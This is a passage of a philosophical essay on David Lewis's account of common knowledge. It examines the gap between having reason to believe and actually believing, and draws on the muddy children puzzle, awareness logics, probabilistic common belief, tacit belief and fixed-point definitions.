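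Lederman holds that a version of the argument also rules out common *belief*, and considers the reply that believing something just means being confident enough of it. He points out that the players would still lack common certainty. That seems true, but they don't need common certainty to have reason to press. Each player wins $1,000 if both press and the mast is taller than 100 centimetres, and pays $100 for pressing otherwise. If Roman is sure about the mast and thinks Columba will press with probability q, pressing is worth 1,000q − 100(1 − q) dollars to him, which is positive whenever q is above one in eleven. Mira doesn't need certainty to get up early either, only a q above two-thirds.

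### Reasons and changes of mind

In *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, Namachivayam (2026) measures a reason by how many times a person might have to change her mind. In the motivating problem, scientists work in laboratories that run different experiments and forbid them to talk to one another. Each scientist can retract a verdict only a limited number of times. They want to end up with the same verdict on a hypothesis, and not to end up affirming it if it is false.

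In this account, a person receives evidence over time and answers yes or no to whether W is true. Her *switching tolerance* is the number of times she is willing to change her answer. She has *inductive reason to believe* W if, given some true evidence, she can start from "yes" and be sure of eventually settling on the right answer, without exceeding her tolerance or changing her answer more often than the best method requires.

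Namachivayam gives the example of Alice, who has promised Bob to keep enough assets in an account as collateral. Let W be the proposition that the account falls short at most twice and then stays in order for good. Bob finds enough in the account and says yes to W. He may then have to change his answer five times: to "no" at the first shortfall, back to "yes" when Alice tops up the account, to "no" and back again at the second shortfall, and to "no" for good at a third. His first look at the account gives him inductive reason to believe W if he tolerates five changes of mind, but not if he tolerates only four. Lewis said that what a state of affairs indicates to a person depends on her inductive standards, and here Bob's standards are just the number of changes he tolerates.

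Inductive reasons can be very weak. Suppose a coin lies under a cup that somebody is about to lift. Whether a person first says that the coin shows heads or that it doesn't, she will have to change her mind at most once. So by Namachivayam's definition, anyone willing to change her mind once has inductive reason both to believe and to disbelieve that the coin shows heads, even though she has no evidence either way.

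Namachivayam also defines a much more demanding notion. Bob has *W as deductive reason to believe* P if he has inductive reason to believe W, and W, together with any true evidence that gives him that reason, entails P. If W is also true, he has a *true reason* to believe P, and P must then be true. If the manager misread the haulier's email and the crate is coming at eight, Mira has no true reason to believe that it is coming at seven, however good the notice looks.

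Namachivayam says that someone with a true reason to believe P "can inductively know" it. A proposition *can become common inductive knowledge* if it follows from some truth that guarantees that everyone can inductively know that truth. Unlike Lewis's definition, this doesn't require everyone to rely on the same basis. Namachivayam considers that requirement stricter than necessary, since people could have different true reasons at each order.

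The word "can" is important here. If the coin shows heads, the person watching the cup has a true reason to believe it does, because she can guess heads now and will turn out to be right. This sense of "reason" may suit scientists who can wait for their experiments to settle the matter, but Mira can't wait, because she has to set her alarm on Thursday night.

### Looking without seeing

So far the question has been how strongly a person's evidence must favour p. A separate question is how much of that evidence she must have taken in. A scene in F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby*, discussed in the debate about Lewis, shows why this matters.

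Gatsby is about to meet Daisy at Nick's house and has had Nick's lawn mown for the occasion. When he arrives and asks whether everything is all right, Nick says the grass looks fine. Gatsby asks what grass he means. Then he looks out of the window and says vaguely that it looks very good, but Nick can tell from his face that he hasn't seen anything.

Gatsby seems to have reason to believe that the lawn looks good, since he cares about it, can tell a mown lawn from an overgrown one, and is looking straight at it. Nick knows all this, so he has reason to believe that Gatsby has reason to believe it. But Nick has even better reason to think that Gatsby *doesn't* believe it. If g is "the lawn looks good", N is Nick, G is Gatsby, and ¬ means "not", then R_N R_G g and R_N ¬B_G g are both true. These are consistent, but Lewis's definition would make it "common knowledge" between the two men that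 the lawn looks good, even though Gatsby plainly hasn't noticed and Nick knows he hasn't.

We could avoid this by saying that people have reason to believe only what they have taken in. Gatsby then has no reason to believe that the lawn looks good. But we would also lose the standard examples of common knowledge. Suppose that two hikers stop because a bear is on the trail ahead. The bear is in plain view of both, yet either hiker might stare at it without taking it in because she is thinking about something else. Their standing there then doesn't guarantee that both have reason to believe that there is a bear, so C1 can fail. The scene at the kettle has the same problem, because A doesn't rule out that Tom is thinking about the school play.

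This is a real dilemma if we want Lewis's definition to capture what people ordinarily mean by common knowledge. On the weaker reading it lets in Gatsby's lawn, and on the stronger one it leaves out the bear. Replacing "has reason to believe" with "knows" throughout the definition keeps Gatsby out, but it doesn't bring back the bear. (Conversation may do better, if a speaker can't count as having told someone something until the hearer has understood.)

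The weaker reading seems to suit Lewis's purposes better. He came to regret the name "common knowledge", and he never said that a basis guarantees belief. The stronger reading would also make his account much less useful, because nobody could tell whether a scene was a basis without first finding out what people were thinking.

If Mira sees Tom gazing at the notice with glazed eyes, she still has reason to believe that he has reason to believe that the crate comes at seven. But she should think it less likely that he will turn up. One could add to the basis A that both of them are visibly reading the notice. That would rule out inattention, but Tom could still read every word and not realise that he needs an earlier bus.

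## What must be added before reasons become beliefs?

Lewis's theorem yields only more reasons to believe, so it doesn't show that Tom will take an earlier bus. For Lewis, whether people form the beliefs they have reason to hold depends on their rationality. Vromen explains that the higher the order of a belief, the higher the degree of rationality needed to form it. People must also actually do some reasoning to form a belief, so Lewis expected them to form only the first few orders.

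Mira needs both her own rationality and *ascribed rationality* to believe that Tom believes the notice. Ascribed rationality is a reason to believe that another person will form the beliefs he has reason to form. Lewis didn't spell out what each order of belief requires, but we can work it out.

### One premise for each order

Let us say that a person *converts* a proposition x if she believes x when she has reason to believe it. In symbols, person i converts x when R_i x → B_i x is true. People convert some propositions and not others. Mira may convert "the crate comes at seven" but not "Tom believes that the crate comes at seven", because she hasn't thought about what Tom believes.

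At the first order, Lewis's theorem gives us R_M p, so if Mira converts p, she believes p.

At the second order, we want B_M B_T p, and the theorem gives us R_M R_T p. Two premises are enough:

1. Mira converts B_T p.
2. Mira has reason to believe that Tom converts p.

Mira has reason to believe that Tom has reason to believe p. By premise 2, she also has reason to believe that if he has such a reason, he believes p. Together, these give her reason to believe that he believes p, and by premise 1 she believes that he does.

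At the third order, we want B_M B_T B_M p, and we need three premises:

1. Mira converts B_T B_M p.
2. Mira has reason to believe that Tom converts B_M p.
3. Mira has reason to believe that Tom has reason to believe that Mira converts p.

The proof changes each R into a B, starting from the right:

- R_M R_T R_M p (Lewis's theorem)
- R_M R_T B_M p (premise 3)
- R_M B_T B_M p (premise 2)
- B_M B_T B_M p (premise 1)

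A belief of order n requires n premises, because the proof starts with n Rs and each needs its own premise. Only premise 1 concerns what Mira does with her own reasons. Premise 3 mentions her, but it concerns her evidence about Tom's evidence, so it could be true even if she never finished reading the notice. If Oskar had also been at the board, for Mira to believe that Tom believes that *Oskar* believes p, she would need reason to believe that Tom has reason to believe that Oskar converts p.

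The proof also relies on the application rule, which lets Mira combine her reasons. The step that uses premise 3 takes place inside Tom's reasons, so she must also have reason to believe that *his* reasons combine in this way. Vromen's proof of Lewis's theorem already assumes both. At the fourth order, Mira must have reason to believe that Tom has reason to believe that her reasons combine, and at order n this assumption is nested in n − 2 layers of reasons. The assumption is modest at any depth, unless a reason to believe is just a probability above some threshold.

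So higher-order beliefs are more demanding. Mira has to turn her reasons for a more complicated proposition into a belief, and she needs more reasons concerning other people's thinking. She could reason superbly and still lack the second-order belief, because her skill at reasoning is no evidence that Tom pays attention.

The scene at the kettle doesn't establish premise 2 either, because it is evidence of what Tom can see, and premise 2 is about what he does with what he sees. Mira needs other evidence for that premise, such as years of working with him. If he has missed three notices this month, she may have no reason to think that he turns his reason to believe p into a belief, even on the one morning when he reads the board carefully. Nick has the same problem with Gatsby and the lawn.

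The waiter who spilled the gravy also relies on ascribed rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his apology works only if the guest can work out what he means by it, and he has to know that she can. If each also knows that the other can draw the same inferences, she can know that he knows that she knows that he knows he is at fault, which is fourth-order knowledge. But the argument for that fourth order applies only "if the guest considers this question", and she may be thinking about her stained gown instead.

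### Three muddy children

A famous puzzle shows what happens when these premises hold and when they don't. Aaronson tells it with a hundred children in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015), but three are enough. Ada, Ben and Cleo sit in a circle, all with mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their teacher announces that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then asks anyone who knows their own is muddy to stand up. Nobody stands. The teacher asks again, and still nobody stands. The third time, all three stand up.

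Ada starts by supposing that her forehead is clean. Then Ben sees only one muddy forehead, Cleo's, and he can reason that if his were clean too, Cleo would have seen two clean foreheads. Since she had just heard that somebody was muddy, she would have known it was her and stood up at the first question. She didn't, so Ben would have realised by the second question that he was muddy, and he would have stood up then. But he didn't, so Ada's forehead can't be clean.

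The announcement gave the children new knowledge, even though all three could already see mud and knew that the others could see some. Before it, they lacked third-order knowledge, meaning that none of them knew that the others knew that all three could see mud. For all Ada knew, she was clean. If she was, then for all Ben knew, he was clean too, and if they were both clean, Cleo would see no mud and not know there was any. The announcement ruled this out because everyone heard it and saw everyone else hear it.

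Ada's argument needs three premises, like the third-order belief about the crate:

1. Ada draws the conclusion that her reasons support.
2. Ada has reason to believe that Ben would draw the right conclusion from Cleo's staying seated.
3. Ada has reason to believe that Ben has reason to believe that Cleo would draw the right conclusion from seeing two clean foreheads.

Without the last two, she could learn nothing from nobody standing up, because a child who has thought hard and can't tell whether she is muddy looks just like a child who hasn't thought about it.

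Suppose now that only Cleo is muddy, and that she is thinking about lunch. She sees two clean foreheads and has heard the announcement, so she has conclusive reason to believe that she is muddy, but she doesn't form the belief and stays seated at the first question. Ben sees that Ada is clean and Cleo is muddy. He reasons that if he were clean, Cleo would have stood up, so he must be muddy. Ada draws the same conclusion about herself. At the second question, Ada and Ben both stand up, although they are clean, and Cleo stays seated. Their logic was valid, but they wrongly assumed that Cleo would form the belief she had conclusive reason to form.

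If all three are muddy, Cleo's daydreaming doesn't stop Ada from reaching the right conclusion. Ada's argument depends on Ben's reasoning and on his *trust* in Cleo's reasoning, and neither requires Cleo to be paying attention. Ada and Ben correctly stand up at the third question.

Premise 3 can also fail when everybody reasons perfectly. Suppose all three are muddy, but Ada has heard Ben and Cleo each complain that the other never listens. She has no reason to think either of them learnt anything when the other stayed seated at the first question. So even if Ben and Cleo are both excellent listeners, she can't infer that she is muddy when they stay seated at the second question, and she has no grounds for standing up at the third.

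The usual mathematical treatment of the puzzle can't represent these failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version with three diners, Cathy, Jennifer and Mark, who may have barbecue sauce on their faces. There are eight possible states, one for each combination of clean and messy faces. Before anyone speaks, Cathy can't distinguish states that differ only in whether her own face is clean. If the other two are clean, the cook's announcement that someone is messy rules out the state in which all three are clean, and in the model Cathy then knows that she is messy. The model can't describe a Cathy who hears the cook, sees two clean faces, and fails to infer that she is messy. Standard models of this kind treat people as knowing everything that follows from what they know. They therefore assume the conversion we wanted to explain, for everyone and at every order.

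### Faultless reasoners

Cubitt and Sugden asked what it would take for a public event to produce *common belief*, in which everyone believes p, everyone believes that everyone believes p, and so on without end. Their answer shows how much must be added before reasons become beliefs, though Vromen notes that they accepted that the assumptions they needed were unrealistic and not what Lewis had in mind.

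Cubitt and Sugden suppose that people are *faultless reasoners*, who believe everything they have reason to believe. Let F be the proposition that everyone in the group is a faultless reasoner. It isn't enough for F to be true. If Mira and Tom are both faultless but neither has any reason to think so of the other, each will believe that the crate comes at seven but have no belief about what the other believes. So they require A, the basis for common knowledge that p, to be a basis for common knowledge that F as well, which means that Mira and Tom must have common reason to believe that they are both faultless.

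Cubitt and Sugden also need two more axioms about indication:

- A3: If A ind_i x and A ind_i y, then A ind_i (x and y).
- A5: If A ind_i x, and x entails y, then A ind_i y.

Suppose that A indicates some proposition x to both Mira and Tom. We can then show that it also indicates to Mira that Tom believes x:

1. A ind_M R_T x (as in the proof of Lewis's theorem)
2. A ind_M F (because A is a basis for F)
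3. A ind_M (R_T x and F) (from 1 and 2, by A3)
4. A ind_M B_T x (from 3, by A5, since a faultless reasoner with reason to believe x believes it)

The same argument works with the names exchanged, and for what A indicates to each of them about their own beliefs. So A indicates to both of them every proposition formed by putting any number of Bs in front of p. By A1, they have reason to believe all of these propositions, and since they really are faultless, they believe them all.

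The proof uses the truth of F only in its last sentence. The earlier steps depend on what people have reason to believe about F. One basis for F replaces the endless list of premises about which people have reason to think which others will convert, just as one notice replaces endless whispers about the crate.

Such a basis is hard to imagine. Seeing two sleepy people wait for a kettle is no evidence that either will draw every conclusion the evidence supports. Any evidence for F would also be misleading, because F is false of every group of human beings. Philosophers sometimes stipulate something similar. Bozdag and Roy, for example, assume that Roman and Columba are ideal reasoners and that this is public between them. That assumption is reasonable in an argument about what makes a fact public, but it sets aside people who don't form the beliefs they have reason to form.

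*Common Knowledge and the Theory of Interaction* makes a related objection to game theorists' account of common knowledge, arguing that such knowledge can't be "bootstrapped" because you always need some of it to get more. Cubitt and Sugden's result starts from common *reason* to believe F and ends with common *belief* in p, so it isn't strictly circular. But it does need one endless list, about rationality, to produce another about a crate.

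In a game that Aaronson describes, everyone picks a number between 0 and 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the players are perfectly rational, know that they are, know that they know it, and so on, they all pick 0. But in experiments with ordinary people, the best guess is about 20. People seem to start from 50, multiply by two-thirds a few times (33, 22, 15), and stop. A faultless reasoner who knows this should also pick about 20, because she has no reason to believe that the others will carry the reasoning all the way to 0, even though she could.

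### Lists of what people are aware of

Sillari's logic allows for people who convert some propositions and not others. It gives each person an *awareness set*, which is a list of propositions. Write Aw_i x for "x is in i's awareness set". Sillari's rule is then:

- B_i x if and only if R_i x and Aw_i x.

If Tom is daydreaming at the board, p isn't in his awareness set, so he doesn't believe p even though he has reason to. If he takes in the hour but forgets about his bus, his awareness set includes p but not "I need an earlier bus".

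The rule also gives a meaning to Lewis's degrees of rationality. Vromen explains that a person has first-order rationality about p if p is in his awareness set, and second-order rationality if the set also contains propositions about what others believe, such as B_T p. For Mira to believe that Tom believes p, B_T p must be in her set, and she must have reason to believe that p is in his. These are the two premises of the second-order derivation in different notation. Mira's set can also stop at the third or fourth order, so she needn't have infinitely many beliefs.

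According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dekel and colleagues showed in 1998 that standard possible-worlds models can't represent people who are unaware of something. To represent such people and still use possible worlds, we need to add a separate component to the model, such as awareness sets.

But they don't explain why anyone forms a belief. Vromen takes this complaint from Paternotte (2011), who argues in *Being realistic about common knowledge* that Sillari's account reduces rationality to a list of formulas and takes the list as given. For example, Tom has reason to believe that he needs an earlier bus, but he doesn't believe it. By Sillari's rule, the proposition must be missing from his awareness set, yet our only evidence that it's missing is that he doesn't believe it. Whenever a person has reason to believe a proposition, it is in his awareness set if and only if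 he believes it.

The word "aware" is misleading too. Mira might wonder at length whether Tom has read the notice without recalling that he was standing next to her. She is aware of the question in the ordinary sense, but B_T p can't be in her awareness set because she hasn't drawn the conclusion. The rule also permits sets that no person would have, such as one that contains a ninth-order belief about the crate but not the second-order one. An account of belief formation should explain why people don't have such sets.

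Awareness sets are still useful because they keep reasons separate from beliefs and let us state exactly who failed to turn which reasons into beliefs. But someone has to fill in the sets using outside information, for example by finding out what people attend to and how many layers of belief they can follow.

### Confidence instead of certainty

Paternotte thinks every existing account of common knowledge is either too strong for people with limited minds or too weak to describe the state they are in. He offers a "realistic" definition based on Lewis's and shows that it is formally equivalent to *probabilistic common belief*, which replaces certainty with confidence above some threshold. If the threshold is 90 per cent, everyone thinks the proposition at least 90 per cent likely, everyone thinks it at least 90 per cent likely that everyone does, and so on.

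The figure need not fall at each order, even though Mira may have doubts both about Tom and about what Tom thinks of her. Let N be the proposition that Mira and Tom have both taken in the notice. Suppose that anyone who has taken it in, and has seen the other standing there, is 90 per cent confident that the other has taken it in too. Then whenever N is true, both think N at least 90 per cent likely. Since N guarantees that both have this confidence, each must also think it at least 90 per cent likely that both have it. We can repeat this step for ever, and the figure never drops below 90.

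In that example, a single doubt about whether the other person took in the notice covers every order at once. The result is very different if each step requires separate thinking that might not happen. Suppose Tom will come at seven only if he takes in the notice, works out that Mira has taken it in, and remembers about his bus. Mira gives the first a 90 per cent chance, the second 80 per cent if the first happens, and the third 90 per cent if the first two do. The probability that he comes is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65 per cent. Getting up early is worthwhile for Mira only if that probability is above two-thirds, so she should stay in bed, even though she thinks Tom will probably manage each step.

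Paternotte's *Realistic common knowledge* separates two criticisms of the formal definitions. One is that they demand idealised cognitive capacities, and the other is that they are implausible for people who can always be mistaken. Probabilities answer the second well, because Mira doesn't have to be certain that Tom converts p, and nobody has to be faultless. Bozdag and Roy cite Paternotte's approach as one way to model inferences that new information could defeat.

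Using probabilities does less to answer the first criticism. Probabilistic common belief still requires Mira to have an endless series of degrees of confidence. If she has never wondered what Tom thinks about her, it isn't obvious that she is 90 per cent confident of anything on the subject. The calculation with N assumes that she forms the required confidence about Tom's confidence once she has read the notice. That might be true, but it is a claim about how people think, which the mathematics can't establish.

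### Why higher orders are harder

None of this explains why a person who easily forms a second-order belief gets lost at the fifth. Vromen suggests that this happens because reasons become more complex as the order rises. Getting from one order of reasons to the next takes only a weak logic, but each step joins reasons together into a larger one, which might take much more rationality to turn into a belief.

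We can check this by counting the parts of the reasons in Vromen's proof. Mira's reason to believe p has two parts: her sight of the scene, and her reason to believe that the scene implies p. Her reason to believe that Tom has reason to believe p has six:

- her sight of the scene
- her reason to believe that if the scene is as described, Tom has reason to believe that it is
- her reason to believe that Tom has reason to believe that the scene implies p
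- her reasons to believe three elementary principles of logic

At the third order, the number of parts in Mira's reason depends on C4, the axiom about shared standards. C4 guarantees that she has some reason to believe that Tom would draw the same second-order conclusion from the scene as she does, but it does not specify what that reason consists of. If that reason is a single item, such as long acquaintance with Tom, her third-order reason also has six parts, and higher orders add no more. If it has to contain as many parts as her own reason for drawing the conclusion, her third-order reason has ten parts, and each further order adds four.

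So Vromen's explanation works only with an extra assumption about C4. Even then, the reasons grow at a steady rate, while Vromen wants to explain a rapid rise in the demands on rationality. Perhaps a reason with fourteen parts is much more than twice as hard to follow as one with six, but that would be a fact about human memory and attention, which no logic of reasons can establish. Complexity also can't be the full explanation, because Tom missed the hour on the notice even though his reason for it had only two parts.

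*What Is Common Knowledge?* (2012) argues that the usual definition, iterated common knowledge, bears no resemblance to Lewis's own and is incompatible with his purpose. It proposes changing the concept to match Lewis's more closely, and looking for explanations that take into account the cognitive limits of real people. It also argues that existing formal models fail to distinguish full common knowledge from a finite number of levels.

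The example of the three diners shows how that can happen. There are only eight states, and each further order of mutual knowledge can only shrink the set of states in which it holds or leave that set unchanged. After a few orders the set stops shrinking, and from then on a finite order of knowledge is equivalent to the endless series in the model.

The third-order derivation needs three premises, and a fourth would add nothing. The proposal rightly directs attention to how many of these premises real people satisfy, though a new definition doesn't establish which ones Mira satisfies. Aaronson thinks that people can't reason reliably beyond three or four levels. Three muddy children might just manage to stand up at the right moment, but with a hundred children the puzzle requires a hundred levels.

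## Could someone believe the whole chain without working through it?

The psycholinguist Herbert Clark rejected common belief in 1996 because an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs "requires an infinitely large mental capacity". His objection seems obvious if people can't reason beyond three or four levels, but Lederman replies that people already believe infinitely many things. He knows, for example, that there isn't exactly one unicorn, that there aren't exactly two, and so on for every number. He has surely never thought about most of these numbers, but it would be odd to say that he has no view on whether there are exactly 5,318 unicorns.

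A belief is *tacit* if a person holds it without having thought about it. Tacit beliefs make it harder to distinguish having a reason to believe something from believing it. Mira has probably never asked whether Tom believes that she believes that the crate comes at seven. If she can believe it anyway, she and Tom may both have believed everything on the endless list since they stood at the kettle.

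Philosophers and psychologists use the word "belief" broadly enough that someone could believe the whole chain without working through it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, people can believe something without reflecting on it, and only a few of an adult's beliefs can be at the front of the mind at one time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a belief *occurrent* while it is at the front of the mind and *standing* when it isn't. For example, Eve believes that birds are cute even when she isn't watching a sparrow take a dust bath. A *tacit* belief is one that has never been occurrent.

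So Lederman seems right that infinity alone is no obstacle to common belief. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) reaches a similar conclusion about computer systems. Real machines have finitely many internal states, so common knowledge among them amounts to "everyone knows that everyone knows" repeated some finite number of times. That number may be so large that the machines couldn't count up to it. But if they can't attain common knowledge, they already fail at some finite number of repetitions, so the infinite definition isn't the obstacle.

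### Tacit beliefs and readiness to act

Lederman's beliefs about numbers of unicorns all follow from his belief that there are no unicorns. If Tom is thinking about the school play, he hasn't taken in any of the notice, so he has no belief from which "the crate comes at seven" follows, and he doesn't believe it even tacitly. The unicorn example therefore doesn't apply when people miss the evidence altogether.

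They might help Mira, if she has read the notice and seen Tom in front of it. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person who believes something typically behaves in ways that would satisfy her desires if it were true, and she relies on it in her reasoning wherever it is relevant. A tacit belief has to be ready to guide her behavior and reasoning in these ways when it becomes relevant. Otherwise it is only something she would come to believe if she thought about it.

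If a stranger offers Mira a bet that there are exactly 5,318 unicorns, she turns it down at once. She would turn down a bet on 9,412,006 unicorns just as quickly, because she can ignore the number.

Suppose that on Thursday evening she wonders whether to text Tom that she has seen the notice. The text is pointless if Tom already believes that she has, so her decision depends on whether she believes that Tom believes that she believes p, which is a third-order belief. She may know the answer immediately, or she may have to think back to Wednesday morning. Tom was standing next to her, but she ran off to answer the phone, and he may have thought she hadn't finished reading. If she has to work it out this way, she is forming the belief on Thursday evening and didn't have it before. She also can't ignore the number of layers as she ignored the number of unicorns, because each layer changes whose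 point of view she has to take.

Lederman cites experiments in which people were close to chance at remembering reports that contained six nested attitudes. Forgetting a convoluted report isn't the same as lacking the belief, but a person who can't keep a proposition in mind is unlikely to be ready to act on it.

Even a ready answer may not be enough. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) discusses people who sincerely agree with a claim whenever they think about it, but whose decisions and automatic reactions don't fit it. Suppose a colleague asks Mira whether Tom knows about the crate, and she says, "Of course, he was standing next to me." That night she decides to sleep in because she thinks there is no point in turning up alone. She judged correctly when asked, but that judgement didn't guide her decision, and the crate stays outside.

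Readiness comes in degrees, so there is no exact order at which tacit belief stops. Most people who read a notice side by side probably believe that the other person knows what it says, whether or not they think about it. It is much harder to accept that they also hold the fifth-order belief.

### Logical omniscience

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker has argued that an endless series of beliefs is easier to have than one that stops. In a passage that Lederman quotes, Stalnaker suggests that we should think of the mind as representing the possibilities a person hasn't ruled out, rather than as storing beliefs as sentences. She believes whatever is true in all of those possibilities. To have a belief of the sixth order but not the seventh, she would have to represent a possibility in which the seventh is false, and that distinction is far too subtle for most of us.

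Lederman doubts that it takes any effort to leave a possibility open. For every n above 100 trillion, his beliefs allow that there are exactly n stars, but he has never represented most of these possibilities in any serious sense. Another apparent problem is that Stalnaker's view leaves no room for a proposition that Mira's other beliefs settle but that she has never worked out. On that view, she either believes a proposition or leaves open a possibility in which it is false.

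People in the usual possible-worlds models, like the one for the muddy children, also believe everything that follows from their beliefs, including every tautology. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*.

Models that assume logical omniscience hide the gap between reasons and beliefs because they use one symbol for both what a person's information supports and what she believes. Jaakko Hintikka, who pioneered these models in 1962, considered another reading, in which the symbol for knowledge means only that something *follows* from what the person knows. On that reading, the model describes something close to reasons to believe and doesn't specify which conclusions anyone draws.

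Models with several people involve even stronger assumptions. Lederman explains that modellers usually impose an assumption about knowledge by making it true in every state of the model. Everyone then knows it in every state, so everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If a modeller assumes in this way that Mira and Tom draw every conclusion their information supports, this becomes common knowledge between them. The model then includes all the premises about ascribed rationality that a fiftieth-order belief requires, although nobody has stated or defended them.

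One remedy is to impose such assumptions only at the state that represents the actual world. Lederman and Peter Fritz show that standard models can then represent unawareness, despite the results of Dekel and colleagues.

Thomason (2021), in *Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes, and Social Reasoning*, argues that common attitudes are no worse than similar idealisations that have proved useful in logic and economics. That is reasonable if we want to explain why drivers keep to the right, but less helpful for finding out whether Mira has drawn a particular conclusion, since that is already an assumption of the model.

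### Logics for people with limited time

Logicians have several ways to distinguish what a person believes from what those beliefs imply. In 1984 Hector Levesque distinguished *explicit* beliefs, which a person actually holds, from *implicit* beliefs, which include everything that follows from the explicit ones. Levesque replaced complete possible worlds with situations, which can leave questions unsettled. A situation that includes nothing about the weather in Lima makes neither "it is raining in Lima" nor "it isn't raining in Lima" true. Mira can therefore have explicit beliefs about the crate without explicitly believing that it is either raining in Lima or not.

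An implicit belief differs from a reason to believe. If Tom is daydreaming, he has reason to believe p, but p doesn't follow from anything he explicitly believes, so he doesn't believe it even implicitly. If he has noticed the time and knows when his bus arrives, he implicitly believes that he needs an earlier bus, although the thought may not have crossed his mind. Lederman's unicorn example shows that people have a great many implicit beliefs, some ready for use and others that would take hours to work out.

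In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern extended Levesque's logic to several people and to beliefs about beliefs. They also proposed a second logic, in which a person must be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. In this logic, an explicit belief is an implicit belief that the person is aware of. Sillari later adapted this rule to Lewis's theory.

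Kurt Konolige's thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, comes closer to describing how people think. Each agent starts with some basic beliefs and a set of rules for drawing conclusions, and believes whatever the rules yield. The rules can be incomplete, so the agent may never reach some valid conclusions.

Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi went further in 1994 with *algorithmic knowledge*. In their account, an agent has a procedure that uses the agent's information to return "yes", "no" or "don't know" to a question. The agent algorithmically knows something only if the procedure returns "yes" for it.

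Suppose Mira's procedure takes one step to settle whether the crate comes at seven, and one more for each further layer of belief. If she has time for four steps, it answers "yes" up to the fourth order and "don't know" at the fifth, even though she has reasons to believe at every order. The question about unicorns takes one step for any number, so the same procedure gives her knowledge of infinitely many facts about unicorns.

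The definition applies even if nobody has run the procedure, as long as it *would* output "yes". Algorithmic knowledge is therefore a good way to make tacit belief precise, provided we set a sensible time limit. If Mira's procedure needs until Saturday to work out what Tom expects her to do, the answer comes too late to use in deciding whether to get up on Friday.

### Beliefs not worth forming

A person can leave a supported belief unformed without making a mistake. Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people shouldn't clutter their minds with trivialities. From "the crate comes at seven", Mira could conclude that the crate comes at seven or Lima is under water, that the crate comes at seven or Lima is on fire, and so on indefinitely. Each conclusion follows, but drawing it takes time and memory that she could use for something else.

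Many higher-order beliefs are clutter too. If Mira is already nearly certain that Tom will come, a fifth-order belief about what he thinks she thinks is unlikely to change her plans. But if she puts the chance at 65 per cent, just short of the two-thirds she needs, another minute's thought about him could be worth two hours' sleep or a crate. She often can't tell, though, whether a line of thought will matter until she has followed it. Tom can cite Harman's advice if he never wonders what Mira thinks he thinks, but not if he forgets about his bus.

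### One thought instead of infinitely many

The unicorn beliefs all rest on the belief that there are no unicorns. Lederman asks what basic belief would play that role for common belief. One candidate comes from a definition of common knowledge that doesn't list the orders.

Harman proposed it informally in 1977, and the logician Jon Barwise made it precise in 1988. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, once the waiter has apologised for spilling the gravy, he and the guest are in a setting in which they have both heard the apology *and know that they are in this setting*. The description refers to itself. If E means "everyone knows", it is common knowledge that p when some proposition C is true that satisfies:

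- C if and only if E(p and C)

The endless list follows by substitution:

1. C is true, so everyone knows that p and C. In particular, everyone knows p, and everyone knows C.
2. C is equivalent to E(p and C), so everyone knows that everyone knows that p and C. In particular, everyone knows that everyone knows p.
3. Substituting again gives the third order, and so on.

Mathematicians call C a *fixed point* because putting C into the expression "E(p and …)" gives C back. A contradiction is also a fixed point, since nobody can know one, so Barwise chose the *greatest* fixed point, the one true in the most worlds. Under the usual assumptions about knowledge, this definition is equivalent to the endless list.

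Mira could hold the whole chain as a single thought: "The crate comes at seven, and we both know all of this." Perhaps this is her equivalent of "there are no unicorns". But step 2 takes a statement about what everyone knows and replaces C within it with something equivalent to C. That is legitimate only if people draw the relevant conclusion and know, at each higher order, that others do too.

Lederman makes this explicit in a related definition he calls "shared environment". A group has public information that p if some true description of its surroundings entails both p and that everyone in the group knows the description. Then everyone knows something that entails that everyone knows something that entails p, and so on without limit. But we can shorten "knows something that entails" to "knows" only if everyone in the group is an ideal reasoner.

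The philosopher Margaret Gilbert handles this by giving each person an imaginary counterpart, a "smooth reasoner" with no limits on time, memory or reasoning ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert counts a fact as common knowledge if it is open to the counterparts at every order and the real people know that it is. Gilbert does not explicitly claim that real people know everything their counterparts work out. Mira could therefore have common knowledge in Gilbert's sense without knowing what Tom expects her to expect.

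A single thought can therefore stand in for the endless list only if the thinker can derive from it whichever order she needs, in time to use it. People's sense that an event is public may work this way.

### Comparing two models

Cranefield and colleagues wanted software agents to work out for themselves what is common knowledge. They built on Lewis's conditions because the fixed-point definition doesn't explain how anything *becomes* common knowledge, and because the logician Sergei Artemov had argued that the usual proof systems for it practically rule out automated proof search.

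Besides a record of what it perceives and believes, their agent keeps two nested models of "any fool", an outer one and an inner one. In the Athenian example, the agent is a citizen in the Agora who can see a monument stating that Hipparchus is a traitor. Cranefield gives it seven rules, including these:

- I believe what I perceive.
- People in the Agora perceive that they are there.
- Citizens believe public information on monuments.
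- Other citizens have the same rules as me.

Let A be a set of things the agent perceives, such as the inscription and the fact that it is public information, and let P be the proposition that Hipparchus is a traitor. The program checks its own versions of Lewis's conditions:

- C1: If the agent perceives A, then any fool perceives A.
- C2: If any fool perceives A, it follows by the rules that any fool takes any other fool to perceive A.
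- C3: If any fool perceives A, it follows by the rules that any fool believes P.

Finally, the program checks whether the outer and inner models contain the same percepts, beliefs and rules, ignoring the labels that show which model is which.

The agent perceives A, so by C1 any fool perceives it, and by C3 any fool believes P. Suppose the inner and outer models match. Then every derivation from A in the outer model has an exact copy from A in the inner model. One outer derivation ends in "any fool believes P", so its copy ends in "any fool believes that any fool believes P". C2 puts A into the inner model, so the agent can draw that conclusion too. This gives the agent a longer derivation from A in the outer model, which also has a copy one layer further in, and the same step can be repeated indefinitely.

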